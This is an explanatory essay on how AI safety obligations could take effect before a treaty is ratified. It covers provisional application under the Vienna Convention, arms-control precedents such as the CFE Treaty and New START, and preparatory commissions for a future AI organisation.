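# Putting AI safety obligations into effect before a treaty is ratified

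## How treaties take effect and where AI agreements stand

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. When many states take part, a minister's signature usually does not bind the state to the treaty's main obligations. The state must later ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound by it, and the treaty takes effect only once enough states have done so. That wait lasted about six months for the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

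Governments have written one treaty on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024 and is not yet in force. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked them for something broader, a global framework for managing AI risk. If they write that framework as a treaty, its safety obligations will also have to wait until it enters into force, unless states find a way to start them sooner.

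### From negotiation to entry into force

Diplomats negotiate a treaty's text at a conference or inside an international organisation, and then adopt it. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a proposed treaty. At a conference, adoption normally requires a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting. Adoption does not oblige states to carry out the treaty's terms.

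Signature comes next, usually during a set period and at a place named in the treaty, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister may sign on their own authority. Anyone else needs a written authorisation called full powers, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for governments by UN treaty lawyers. A state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive obligations under the treaty, but it declares its intention to take steps towards being bound and accepts a limited duty of good faith. Some treaties allow a "definitive" signature, which binds the state without a later step, but governments mostly use it for treaties between two countries. The handbook's multilateral examples concern railways in the Arab Mashreq and vehicle inspections.

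Ratification takes two steps. First, the government obtains whatever domestic approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree. The government then deposits a signed instrument of ratification with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and its records. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. Even if its parliament has approved a treaty, a state owes other states nothing under it until the instrument is deposited.

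The interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval and pass the necessary legislation before the treaty binds them, as the United Nations explains in its handbook on final clauses, the procedural articles at the end of a treaty. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a government can sign a treaty and leave it with its parliament for decades without breaking a rule. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

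A treaty's final clauses set a threshold for ratification, and the depositary counts the ratifications. Once the threshold is met, the treaty enters into force on the date the clauses fix, without any further decision by governments. It then binds only the states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before that date.

### What binds a state in the meantime

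A few duties start earlier under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on how states make, apply and end treaties.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty ends when the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It can do this simply by sending a notification. The United Nations cites those that the United States and Israel sent about the International Criminal Court, whose statute both had signed. A state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so has the same duty, as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

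The Vienna Convention uses the phrase "object and purpose" seven times, by Kritsiotis's count in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, but does not define it. Lawyers usually read "defeat" in Article 18 narrowly, as covering acts that would leave the treaty without a purpose or make it impossible to perform. The textbook case is a state that signs a treaty to hand over a building and then demolishes the building before ratifying. On this reading, doing something the treaty will later forbid does not by itself breach Article 18. If it did, signature would have nearly the same effect as ratification, and the two-step procedure would be pointless.

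Suppose states sign a treaty with a training compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train an AI model. Before the treaty is in force, a company in a signatory state starts a training run above the limit. Article 18 applies only to states, so it does not bind the company. The government would need a domestic law to stop the run, and one purpose of the interval before ratification is to give states time to pass such laws. The run also would not make the treaty impossible to perform, since the state could still enforce the limit on every later run.

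However, there is a serious argument that a single run might defeat the treaty's purpose if that purpose were to keep a certain kind of system from existing at all, because people can easily copy a trained model's files and may never be able to recall them. Drafters could strengthen this argument by stating that purpose in the preamble. Another state would still have to prove its case, probably without a court empowered by the treaty or inspectors with a right to look. The run would very likely be over before anyone ruled on it. No court has applied Article 18 to AI, so all of this rests on analogy.

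Article 24(4) is more definite but covers less. It puts certain clauses into effect as soon as the treaty's text is adopted: those on authenticating the text, consent to be bound, entry into force, reservations (statements by which a state excludes or modifies part of a treaty for itself), the depositary's functions and other matters that necessarily arise before entry into force. Without this rule a treaty could hardly begin, since the clause on how to ratify it would have no effect until enough states had ratified. In an AI treaty, Article 24(4) would bring into effect the clauses on where governments send their instruments and how the depositary counts them. It would not cover a compute limit, even an urgent one, because states do not need one to bring a treaty into being.

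### How long ratification has taken

Three treaties illustrate the range. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons, and the Paris Agreement addresses climate change.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Threshold | Entry into force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1 July 1968 | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other signatories | 5 March 1970 | 20 months |
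| CWC | 13 January 1993 | 65 ratifications, then 180 days; at least two years after opening | 29 April 1997 | 51 months |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 55 parties with 55% of emissions, then 30 days | 4 November 2016 | 6 months |

The NPT could not enter into force until three named states, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, had ratified it. Britain ratified within five months. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 held up the treaty in the US Senate until March 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union both deposited their instruments of ratification on 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force that day. The requirement worked because all three governments wanted the treaty. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, were not on the list and did not join until 1992. The test ban treaty requires 44 named states to ratify, which is why it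 is still not in force.

The CWC needed ratification by any 65 states, and reaching that number took more than 45 months from the treaty's opening for signature. Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth instrument on 31 October 1996, and the treaty entered into force after a required wait of 180 days. Another weakness of a purely numerical threshold is that states can meet it without the countries that matter most. The United States ratified four days before the CWC entered into force, and Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, ratified only in November 1997.

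The Paris threshold combined a number of parties with a share of emissions. No single country could block the agreement, but the large emitters could if they all stayed out. China and the United States, with about 38% of the emissions that counted, joined at the same time in September 2016, and the European Union's deposit a month later brought the total past the required 55%. The agreement's content also made it easier to join. Governments set their own emissions targets, and President Obama joined without asking the Senate. Six months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly states would ratify a treaty with hard limits and inspections, which would be more like the Chemical Weapons Convention in that respect.

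All three treaties entered into force, so the comparison leaves out those that never did and makes the process look better than it is. It also leaves out the negotiations, which took more than a decade for the CWC.

AI developers work on a shorter timescale. If a training run takes three months, a developer could complete six in succession during the NPT's delay and seventeen during the CWC's. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the technology was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by UNRIC, a UN information office. Some developers seem to agree. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune.

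### The Council of Europe's AI convention

States have been slow to ratify the one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began work on it in 2019. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's Secretary General, hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", Eunews reported.

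The convention has a low threshold for entry into force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and it takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The European Union was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). That first ratification took twenty months, as long as the NPT took to enter into force. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and still only one ratification as of 23 October 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

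The European Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 members has signed in its own name. Unless that changes, the three must come from Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Fifteen such states have signed. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, nearly 31 months after it opened for signature.

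The European Union passed its AI Act in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. In a declaration that Overheid.nl reproduces, it undertakes to apply the convention to private companies through that act, so a lack of legislation probably does not explain why it took twenty months. Other signatories may have more domestic legislation to pass. The United States signed on the first day and has not ratified. China took no part in the drafting, and it could join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

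The convention would not stop a training run even if every signatory ratified it. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people ways to complain, and allow for bans or moratoria on certain applications. But according to the Council of Europe, the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it where they are protecting national security interests. It also excludes research and development, except where testing an AI system could interfere with the rights and institutions it protects. Its slow progress is rather weak evidence about how governments ratify AI treaties, since they may feel less urgency about a general human rights text than about a treaty on catastrophic risk.

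### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. His proposal included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to a UN News text in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

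The scope of Guterres's request is less clear than its deadline suggests. At the close of the same summit, he spoke of a call to "begin discussions" on the framework, as allAfrica also records, which is far easier to do within a year than finishing them. He did not specify a treaty either. The next day, before the Security Council, he again asked states to work toward a framework on AI risk, but he used the words "legally binding instrument" only for lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A political commitment, which is a promise that governments deliberately make non-binding in law, might satisfy the call.

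Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to take up the proposal. AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, described international regulation of AI as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. By then, the US government had obtained a voluntary code of conduct, which a group of American technology executives accepted in September.

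Suppose states opened an AI treaty for signature in November 2027. It would enter into force in May 2028 if it took as long as the Paris Agreement, in July 2029 if it took as long as the NPT, and in February 2032 if it took as long as the CWC.

There are four views of what states should do about that gap. The first is that they should apply the most urgent obligations provisionally from the day they sign. The second is that they should first build the institutions a treaty will need, through a preparatory commission or an interim secretariat, or around a new body such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025. The third is that they should avoid the wait by using political commitments, executive agreements and other instruments that need no ratification. The fourth is that they should wait, because obligations this consequential should not bind a country before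 its parliament has consented.

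## The case for applying AI obligations from signature

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, which means carrying out all or part of it as binding law before it enters into force. The main reason to do this with an AI treaty is that ratification may take years, and a dangerous system could appear in that time. If states agreed to apply the most urgent articles provisionally, those articles could bind them from the day they signed.

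Governments could apply some articles first, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents or a training compute threshold, and leave the rest until their parliaments had voted. A hesitant government might also find a short list of early duties easier to accept than the whole treaty.

Provisional application is well established. By 2016, the United Nations had registered 1,733 treaties subject to it, about 3% of its register, most of them between two parties. The case for using it on AI rests on that practice, especially in arms control, rather than on anything governments have tried with AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no clause on provisional application.

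### How states agree to it and what it binds them to

Under Article 25(1) of the Vienna Convention, states apply a treaty or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or if the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". The article does not specify the legal effects, as Gómez-Robledo points out in *The Provisional Application of Treaties* (2018). The study he led on the subject for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, produced the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021). The guide is not binding and mostly describes rules that the Commission thinks states already follow. It creates no presumption that states should use provisional application.

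Guideline 3 restates Article 25 but leaves out the word "negotiating", because states that took no part in drafting a treaty have sometimes applied it provisionally. A state can also keep applying a treaty provisionally after the treaty has entered into force for others, until it completes its own ratification. States can apply only part of a treaty this way, and the International Law Commission mentions clauses that set up monitoring bodies, which can start work during the provisional stage.

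If the treaty has no clause on provisional application, states can still agree to it in the other ways listed in Guideline 4. They can conclude a separate treaty, which may be as simple as an exchange of letters. They can adopt a resolution at a conference or in an international organisation, so long as it reflects the agreement of the states concerned. In exceptional cases, one state can make a declaration that the others accept.

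States can agree to apply parts of a treaty before it enters into force, even years after signing it. In 2004 the Council of Europe adopted Protocol 14, which reformed the procedures of the European Court of Human Rights, but some parties to the human rights convention resisted ratifying it. In May 2009 the member states agreed in Madrid that any willing state could start applying certain provisions. Ten did so before the protocol entered into force in 2010, according to the UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2017), a survey of more than 400 bilateral and 40 multilateral treaties. Signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention could make a similar agreement now, without amending the convention.

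Guideline 5 leaves the starting date to the states. The usual choices are the date of signature, a fixed calendar date or the day a state sends a notification. States can also attach conditions. The UN Secretariat notes, for instance, that states could provisionally apply a Caribbean agreement setting up a regional standards body only once at least eight of them had signed it.

The central rule is Guideline 6. Unless states agree otherwise, provisional application legally binds them to apply the treaty, or the chosen part of it, in good faith. A 2018 draft, which Gómez-Robledo reproduces, would have required them to apply it "as if the treaty were in force". The Commission dropped those words from the final text because it did not want to equate provisional application with entry into force. Provisional application does not make every rule of treaty law apply, and a state can usually end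 it more easily than it could leave a treaty it had ratified. It also does not change the rights and duties of outside states.

Article 18 would probably not cover a training run that exceeds a treaty's compute threshold before the treaty is in force. But if states had agreed to apply the threshold provisionally, and the treaty required them to prevent such runs, a government that let the run go ahead would be in breach, whether or not the run defeated the treaty's object and purpose. The government would still need a domestic law to stop the company, and possible conflict with national law is the main objection to provisional application.

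Under Guideline 8, a breach during the provisional period is an internationally wrongful act. The general law of state responsibility then applies, so the state must stop the breach and make good the injury. But another state would still need evidence and a forum to press its claim, and provisional application supplies neither unless the articles applied early provide for them.

In Guideline 7, the Commission left open how reservations work during the provisional period because there was so little state practice. Drafters of an AI treaty should state explicitly whether a government may exempt, for example, its military systems from an early obligation. Otherwise the question could first arise during a dispute.

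### Automatic clauses and opt-in clauses

The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) has an annex of clauses from real treaties for drafters to copy. The clauses differ most in what a government must do before the early obligations bind it.

Under an automatic clause, a treaty's obligations apply once a country signs, before it ratifies. The countries of the Sava river basin used such a clause in 2004 for changes to their agreement on the river. Russia and its allies used one in 2009 when they created a joint rapid reaction force, though it made an exception for conflicts with national law. The UN Secretariat found that automatic clauses are common in treaties with a limited membership.

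An opt-in clause lets a state sign without taking on any early obligations, which apply only if it makes a further declaration. The 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that straddle national waters or migrate long distances applies provisionally to any state that consents in writing, from the day the depositary receives the notice. Under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a state can declare that it will apply the core prohibition early, but only when it ratifies or otherwise joins. That avoids most constitutional trouble, since a government that ratifies has normally obtained its parliament's approval already, but it also means the early obligations can't cover the long wait between signature and ratification. The Council of Europe, which produced the AI convention, has used an opt-in clause in a related field, in its 2018 protocol on the automatic processing of personal data.

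States have also combined the two. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the deep-sea mining rules of the Law of the Sea Convention. Governments were in a hurry because the convention was due to enter into force that November with the old rules in it. Every state that had consented to the adoption of the new agreement was bound to apply it provisionally from 16 November unless it notified the depositary otherwise.

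For AI, the choice between an automatic clause and an opt-in clause depends on rivalry between governments. A government may be reluctant to restrain its own developers while a rival's carry on. An automatic clause addresses that worry because every signatory takes on the same duties when it signs, but a government that dislikes the early duties may refuse to sign. An opt-in clause makes signing easier but gives each rival a reason to wait for the other to opt in.

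Drafters could adapt the Caribbean idea of a minimum number so that declarations take effect only once certain states, perhaps the United States and China, have each made one. Any state on the list could then block the early start, much as the named states in the test ban treaty can block its entry into force. This requirement would be easier to meet than the test ban treaty's, though, because a government might be able to make its declaration by letter, without a vote in parliament.

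### What states have done in arms control

Arms control treaties are the closest comparisons, because governments had to accept limits on things they considered vital to their security. The table lists four treaties, including one that governments applied early on two occasions.

| Treaty | States applying it early | What they applied | Provisional period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 protocol | 22 signatories | Listed provisions on data, consultation and preparations | From 19 November 1990, for a renewable 12 months |
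| CFE, 1992 agreement | 29 parties | The whole treaty | 17 July to 9 November 1992 |
| New START | The United States and Russia | Provisions listed in Part Eight of its protocol | 8 April 2010 to 5 February 2011 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria | The whole convention | 14 September to 14 October 2013 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Any state that makes a declaration | Articles 6 and 7 | From the declaration until the treaty is in force for that state |

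**Conventional forces in Europe.** The CFE Treaty limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, as the Warsaw Pact was breaking up, and wanted to keep one another from reconsidering during ratification. The *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) took effect at signature. It covered Articles IX, XIII, XVII and XVIII in full, parts of Articles VII, VIII, XVI and XXI, and sections of the treaty's other protocols.

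These provisions dealt with exchanging information, preparing for inspections and running the Joint Consultative Group, the committee where the parties took their disputes. They did not include Article IV, which capped the number of weapons, or Article XIV, which gave states the right to inspect one another. States therefore began with procedure and left the more demanding obligations until later.

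The procedure soon proved useful. When the committee met ten days after signature, the parties already disagreed about the Soviet figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chronology*. In February 1991 the Soviet Union argued that equipment it had transferred to coastal defence, naval infantry and some other units did not count, and NATO countries suspended ratification. The dispute ended in June, when an extraordinary conference accepted a legally binding Soviet statement. The governments would probably have found somewhere to negotiate without the provisional rules, but the rules gave them a committee and a way to call a conference.

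The second episode came after the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty could enter into force only when every party had deposited its ratification, and the parties now included several new states. By the Helsinki summit of July 1992, Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had not ratified, although the other 26 parties held more than 90% of the weapons. *Europe arms treaty comes into force* (Bellamy, 1992) reported fears that the treaty would never be ratified.

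Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador to the talks, concluded that the parties should apply the whole treaty provisionally. US treaty lawyers "rejected it totally", Hansen recalled in *The Last Crisis*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of the ratification. The secretary of state, the president and key senators then approved the idea, and diplomats in Vienna spent ten days persuading the other states.

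In the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), signed in Helsinki on 10 July, all 29 states agreed to apply every provision of the treaty for 120 days from 17 July. They acted under Article XXI(2), the clause on extraordinary conferences, which they were still applying provisionally. Inspections began about a month after Hansen's idea.

Canada conducted the first NATO inspection in the former Soviet Union on 17 July. The Federation of American Scientists records that NATO had scheduled 251 inspections for the 120-day inspection period. American teams visited 44 sites in former Warsaw Pact countries. In August a Russian team inspected Canadian and American forces in Germany, while Americans watched Russian forces there carry out the first weapons reductions. The last ratifications arrived on 30 October, and the treaty formally entered into force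 on 9 November, five days before the inspection period ended.

The provisional application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in July 1992 is the best evidence that states can apply a demanding arms treaty early, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so from signature. Most of the 29 states had already ratified the treaty by then, and provisional application was needed only because a few had not. An AI treaty that imposed a compute threshold on the day of signature would require more than the CFE states accepted when they signed.

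The inspectors had also had time to practise. The US inspection agency ran 44 mock missions before July 1992, covering 100 sites, some of them in Russia and other Eastern countries.

New START was urgent in 2010 because the 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had expired on 5 December 2009, and its inspections had ended with it. The two governments had issued a joint statement the day before it expired, as *A new START to begin with* (2024) records, but the statement did not keep inspectors in place. The presidents signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and Barack Obama sent it to the Senate on 13 May with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (2010). It entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

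Part Eight of the New START protocol lists the provisions that the United States and Russia agreed to apply before the treaty entered into force. These provisions did not restore the inspections that had stopped in December 2009. American and Russian inspectors returned to each other's bases only after the treaty had entered into force, more than a year later. New START therefore shows that two nuclear rivals will accept some early obligations, but it provides little evidence about early verification.

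Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention was the most urgent case. In August 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. Syria deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September. The convention would normally have bound it 30 days later, but that was too long to wait, so Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally at once.

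The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relied on this declaration when it adopted a plan for Syria's disarmament later that month. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and the destruction of equipment began on 6 October, eight days before the convention entered into force for Syria.

The legal basis for Syria's provisional application was weak. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its drafters never discussed one. The UN Secretary-General circulated Syria's declaration, nobody objected, and Gómez-Robledo treats that silence as agreement. But the International Law Commission, in its commentary on Guideline 4, requires express acceptance and rules out mere non-objection, even though it cites Syria as its example. The Executive Council's decision to act on the declaration could perhaps count as acceptance. Drafters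 of an AI treaty could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that allows any state that joins late to apply the treaty from the day it deposits its instrument.

Syria was also under threat of attack, and the treaty it joined had been in force for 16 years and already had a trained inspectorate. The case is good evidence that a government can take on intrusive obligations within weeks, but much weaker evidence of how a new AI treaty would start without an inspectorate.

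The UN adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April 2013 to regulate international sales of conventional weapons. Under Article 23, a state may declare, when it signs or when it ratifies, that it will apply Articles 6 and 7 provisionally. Article 6 bans certain transfers, such as those that would violate a UN arms embargo. For transfers that Article 6 does not ban, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risk that the weapons will be used for serious abuses.

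*First report on the provisional application of treaties* (Gómez Robledo, 2013) classes the clause as a precaution, used when states want confidence-building measures to start without delay. No single emergency prompted the clause. The treaty took nearly 19 months from its opening for signature to enter into force. During that time, a state that had made the declaration had to check its own arms exports against the two articles. This required no new organisation, because governments already license arms exports.

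This treaty would be the easiest of the four to copy for AI. States could sign the whole text and volunteer to apply two articles through their own regulators. But the governments most willing to volunteer probably already have rules close to what the articles require, so the declarations may change little.

### Whether the precedents are too small or too easy

A sceptic could object that these cases make provisional application look more promising than it is. New START had two parties, Syria acted alone, and the vast majority of treaties that states have applied provisionally are bilateral, whereas companies in many countries can develop AI.

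There is fairly strong precedent for many states applying a treaty provisionally. Twenty-nine states from two former military blocs provisionally applied the CFE Treaty, and the United Nations registered 113 acts of provisional application in one year for the 1994 deep-sea mining agreement. The mining agreement required little of most governments, since nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. But an AI treaty may not need so many states at the beginning. A few countries host the companies that train the most capable models, and early obligations between those countries would cover much of the immediate danger. The harder problem is whether the United States and China would agree, which precedents involving other states can't settle.

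The other half of the objection is that inspectors can count tanks and missiles, whereas a training run happens inside a data centre and produces a set of files. The difference is real, but the CFE treaty had verification problems too. The Soviet Union's official data, submitted in November 1990, listed about 1,000 sites and units open to inspection, down from 1,500 two years before. It had also moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

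Inspectors could not visit every site in 120 days, so the negotiators settled for inspections based on 20% of the declared sites and units, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods* explains. In September 1992 Russia denied American teams access to declared sites, and the resulting dispute lasted four months. States applied the treaty provisionally despite incomplete counts and contested definitions.

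Even so, both sides knew what a tank was, and a tank moved beyond the Urals could not be copied. An AI developer might split one training run across several data centres or classify it as something else. These difficulties would remain after an AI treaty entered into force, so they mainly concern verification. They affect the choice of start date only because governments that start early have less time to prepare their checks.

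Some obligations, such as a duty to report accidents, apply to events, and a state can start fulfilling them without inspectors or an agreed inventory. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states negotiated two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and the other on emergency assistance. Both contain clauses on provisional application. A similar duty to report serious AI incidents could plausibly apply from signature, although other governments might struggle to discover an incident that a state chose to hide.

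A limit on training runs would be more demanding, since other states would want to check compliance. The CFE states had practised inspections for more than a year before they applied their treaty in full, and Syria could rely on the OPCW's inspectors. An AI treaty that imposed such a limit at signature would need people and procedures ready by that day.

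## The case for building the institutions first

Governments need time to recruit and train inspectors for an AI treaty, but they can do much of that preparation before any obligation is in force. They could therefore delay the main obligations until they have ratified the treaty, and start work immediately on staffing, the budget, technical standards and inspector training.

One reason to build the institutions first is that the work may take years. Before anyone could check a compute threshold, states would have to agree on how to count the FLOP used in a training run, what records a data centre must keep, what equipment inspectors may bring and how inspectors will protect a company's trade secrets. If this work starts only when the treaty enters into force, nobody will be able to check the treaty's limit until the work is done.

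The other, political reason is that a government gives up much less by agreeing to help pay for an office than by agreeing to restrain its own developers. It can usually agree to help pay without a parliamentary vote on the treaty, although its parliament may still have to approve the money.

The argument comes from arms control and public health. Proposals for international AI agencies mostly describe the finished agency, with little about who would build it while states are still ratifying the treaty.

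### How a preparatory commission works

A preparatory commission is a temporary body that sets up a treaty's organisation before the treaty is in force. It begins with a founding resolution, which the negotiating states usually adopt with the treaty or soon afterwards. The resolution lists the commission's tasks and specifies when the commission will end. Because the resolution is separate from the treaty, it can take effect without waiting for ratifications.

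This is legally close to provisional application. Gómez Robledo cites the 1946 arrangement that created the World Health Organization's interim body as an example of states provisionally applying part of a treaty through a separate agreement. The difference is that a commission puts only the articles that create an organisation into effect early, and leaves the articles governing states' conduct for later.

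A state that signs the treaty normally gets a seat and a vote on the commission. This is a reason to sign early, because the members will write the first drafts of the rules and states that stay out will have less influence over them.

The resolution also gives the commission legal personality, or at least the legal capacity it needs for its work, so it can rent a building, employ people, buy equipment and sign an agreement with its host country. Without that capacity, another organisation has to do these things for it.

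Money usually comes from assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget that members owe according to an agreed scale. Most commissions adapt the United Nations scale, under which richer countries pay more. Voluntary gifts are easier to arrange, but a body that must recruit inspectors on multi-year contracts needs predictable income.

The members meet in plenary to make decisions and leave the drafting to working groups. In arms control there are typically two, one for administration and budget and one for verification, with groups of specialists below them. These groups draft staff rules, financial rules, inspection manuals, equipment lists and the forms on which states will declare what they have. They cannot change the treaty, and their drafts do not bind the future parties.

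Once the treaty is in force, its parties hold their first conference. The commission hands over its property, records, contracts and recommendations, along with any staff the new organisation wants to keep, and then dissolves. The conference can adopt, amend or reject the draft rules, but it has good reason to adopt most of them, because many of the same governments wrote them and the new organisation cannot work without rules.

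An interim secretariat is a smaller arrangement, in which an existing organisation lends staff to a treaty until the permanent secretariat is ready. The UN Environment Programme did this for the Minamata Convention on mercury, which was adopted in 2013 and entered into force in 2017. The borrowed staff can organise meetings, keep documents and collect reports within weeks, since they already have offices and salaries. But they answer to the head of the organisation that employs them and have no authority to settle a disputed rule, so signatories who disagree about how to count compute need a body of their own in which to negotiate. States can use both together, with a commission to take decisions and a borrowed secretariat to serve it.

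### Three commissions and what they produced

The World Health Organization (WHO), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the High Seas Treaty all had a commission of this kind. The High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters beyond any country's control.

| | WHO Interim Commission | Chemical weapons commission | High Seas commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded by | An arrangement signed on 22 July 1946, with the WHO constitution | A resolution of the signatories, January 1993 | A UN General Assembly resolution, April 2024 |
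| Main period of work | July 1946 to August 1948 | February 1993 to May 1997 | April 2025 to April 2026 |
| Members | 18 named states | All signatories | Open to all UN members |
| Staff | Its own secretariat | Its own provisional technical secretariat | UN staff |
| Treaty in force | 7 April 1948 | 29 April 1997 | 17 January 2026 |
| Main output | Running health services and a new organisation | Inspectors, manuals and equipment | Draft rules for the first conference of the parties |

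The WHO's Interim Commission did the most while waiting for ratification. It took over work from older bodies, including the health section of the League of Nations, which was being wound up. It circulated reports of epidemics, prepared a revision of the international classification of diseases and helped Egypt obtain vaccine and supplies during a cholera outbreak in 1947. The WHO's constitution needed 26 UN members to ratify it, which took more than 20 months. The first World Health Assembly opened in Geneva in June 1948, and the new organisation took over from the commission on 1 September.

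The commission could begin so quickly because it inherited trained people and existing tasks. Its subject was also easier, since a government lost much less when an international office warned its neighbours about cholera than it would by opening a weapons factory to foreigners. The case therefore supports early work on shared services, such as collecting incident reports or comparing test methods, more than early work on inspection.

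The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what an AI treaty would need. Its preparatory commission first met in The Hague in February 1993, less than a month after the convention opened for signature. Over the next four years it drafted the inspection and declaration procedures, decided what equipment inspectors could use, arranged a headquarters and a laboratory, and trained the first inspectors. They began inspections in June 1997, little more than a month after the convention entered into force on 29 April. If recruitment had waited until that date, the ban would have become binding before there were any inspectors to check compliance.

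The commission also shows where this method stops working. Some of the questions it failed to settle looked technical but were really about commercial interests. One was how dilute a mixture containing certain listed chemicals had to be before a company could leave it out of its declarations. Governments with large chemical industries disagreed, and the commission left the question to the parties, who settled it only in 2009. A commission on AI would probably have the same trouble with counting FLOP. Its members could agree fairly easily on how to count the operations in one long run. They would probably find it harder to agree on whether to add the compute used afterwards to refine a model, because the answer would decide which companies fell above the threshold.

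Timing was also a problem, because the convention entered into force 27 months after the earliest possible date. A commission that doesn't know this date in advance can hire inspectors too early and pay them to wait, or hire them too late. The chemical weapons commission delayed much of its recruitment until the last required ratification had fixed the date, then used the 180 days before entry into force to hire. An AI treaty could include a similar notice period, though this would further delay its entry into force.

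The High Seas Treaty entered into force before its commission had finished its work. Governments adopted the text in June 2023, but the commission did not hold its first full session until April 2025. The treaty received its sixtieth ratification that September and entered into force in January 2026, and the commission held its last session in March and April. The commission produced draft rules of procedure and proposals on committees, finances and the secretariat. Its late start did little harm because it did not need inspectors and UN staff did the secretariat work. A similar delay could do a great deal of harm to an AI treaty with a compute threshold.

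The High Seas Treaty also weakens the claim that institutions arouse little resistance. In November 2026 governments were still arguing over where to put its permanent secretariat. Chile and Belgium had made a joint bid to host it, which the US State Department welcomed. China had offered the city of Xiamen, and its Foreign Ministry objected that the joint bid was "problematic in at least six aspects" and that the United States, which is not a party, had no say (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 25, 2026*, 2026). If the United States and China can quarrel over an office for marine biodiversity, they will probably also quarrel over one that holds confidential information on their data centres.

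A dispute over where to put the headquarters is still a smaller obstacle than a dispute over a training limit, and it did not stop the treaty from entering into force. Drafters could avoid some of the dispute by naming a temporary location in the founding resolution and letting the parties choose the permanent one.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already tried to build an institution for AI. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global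 AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement is a treaty, but unlike the Council of Europe's convention, it sets up an organisation and does not regulate AI systems.

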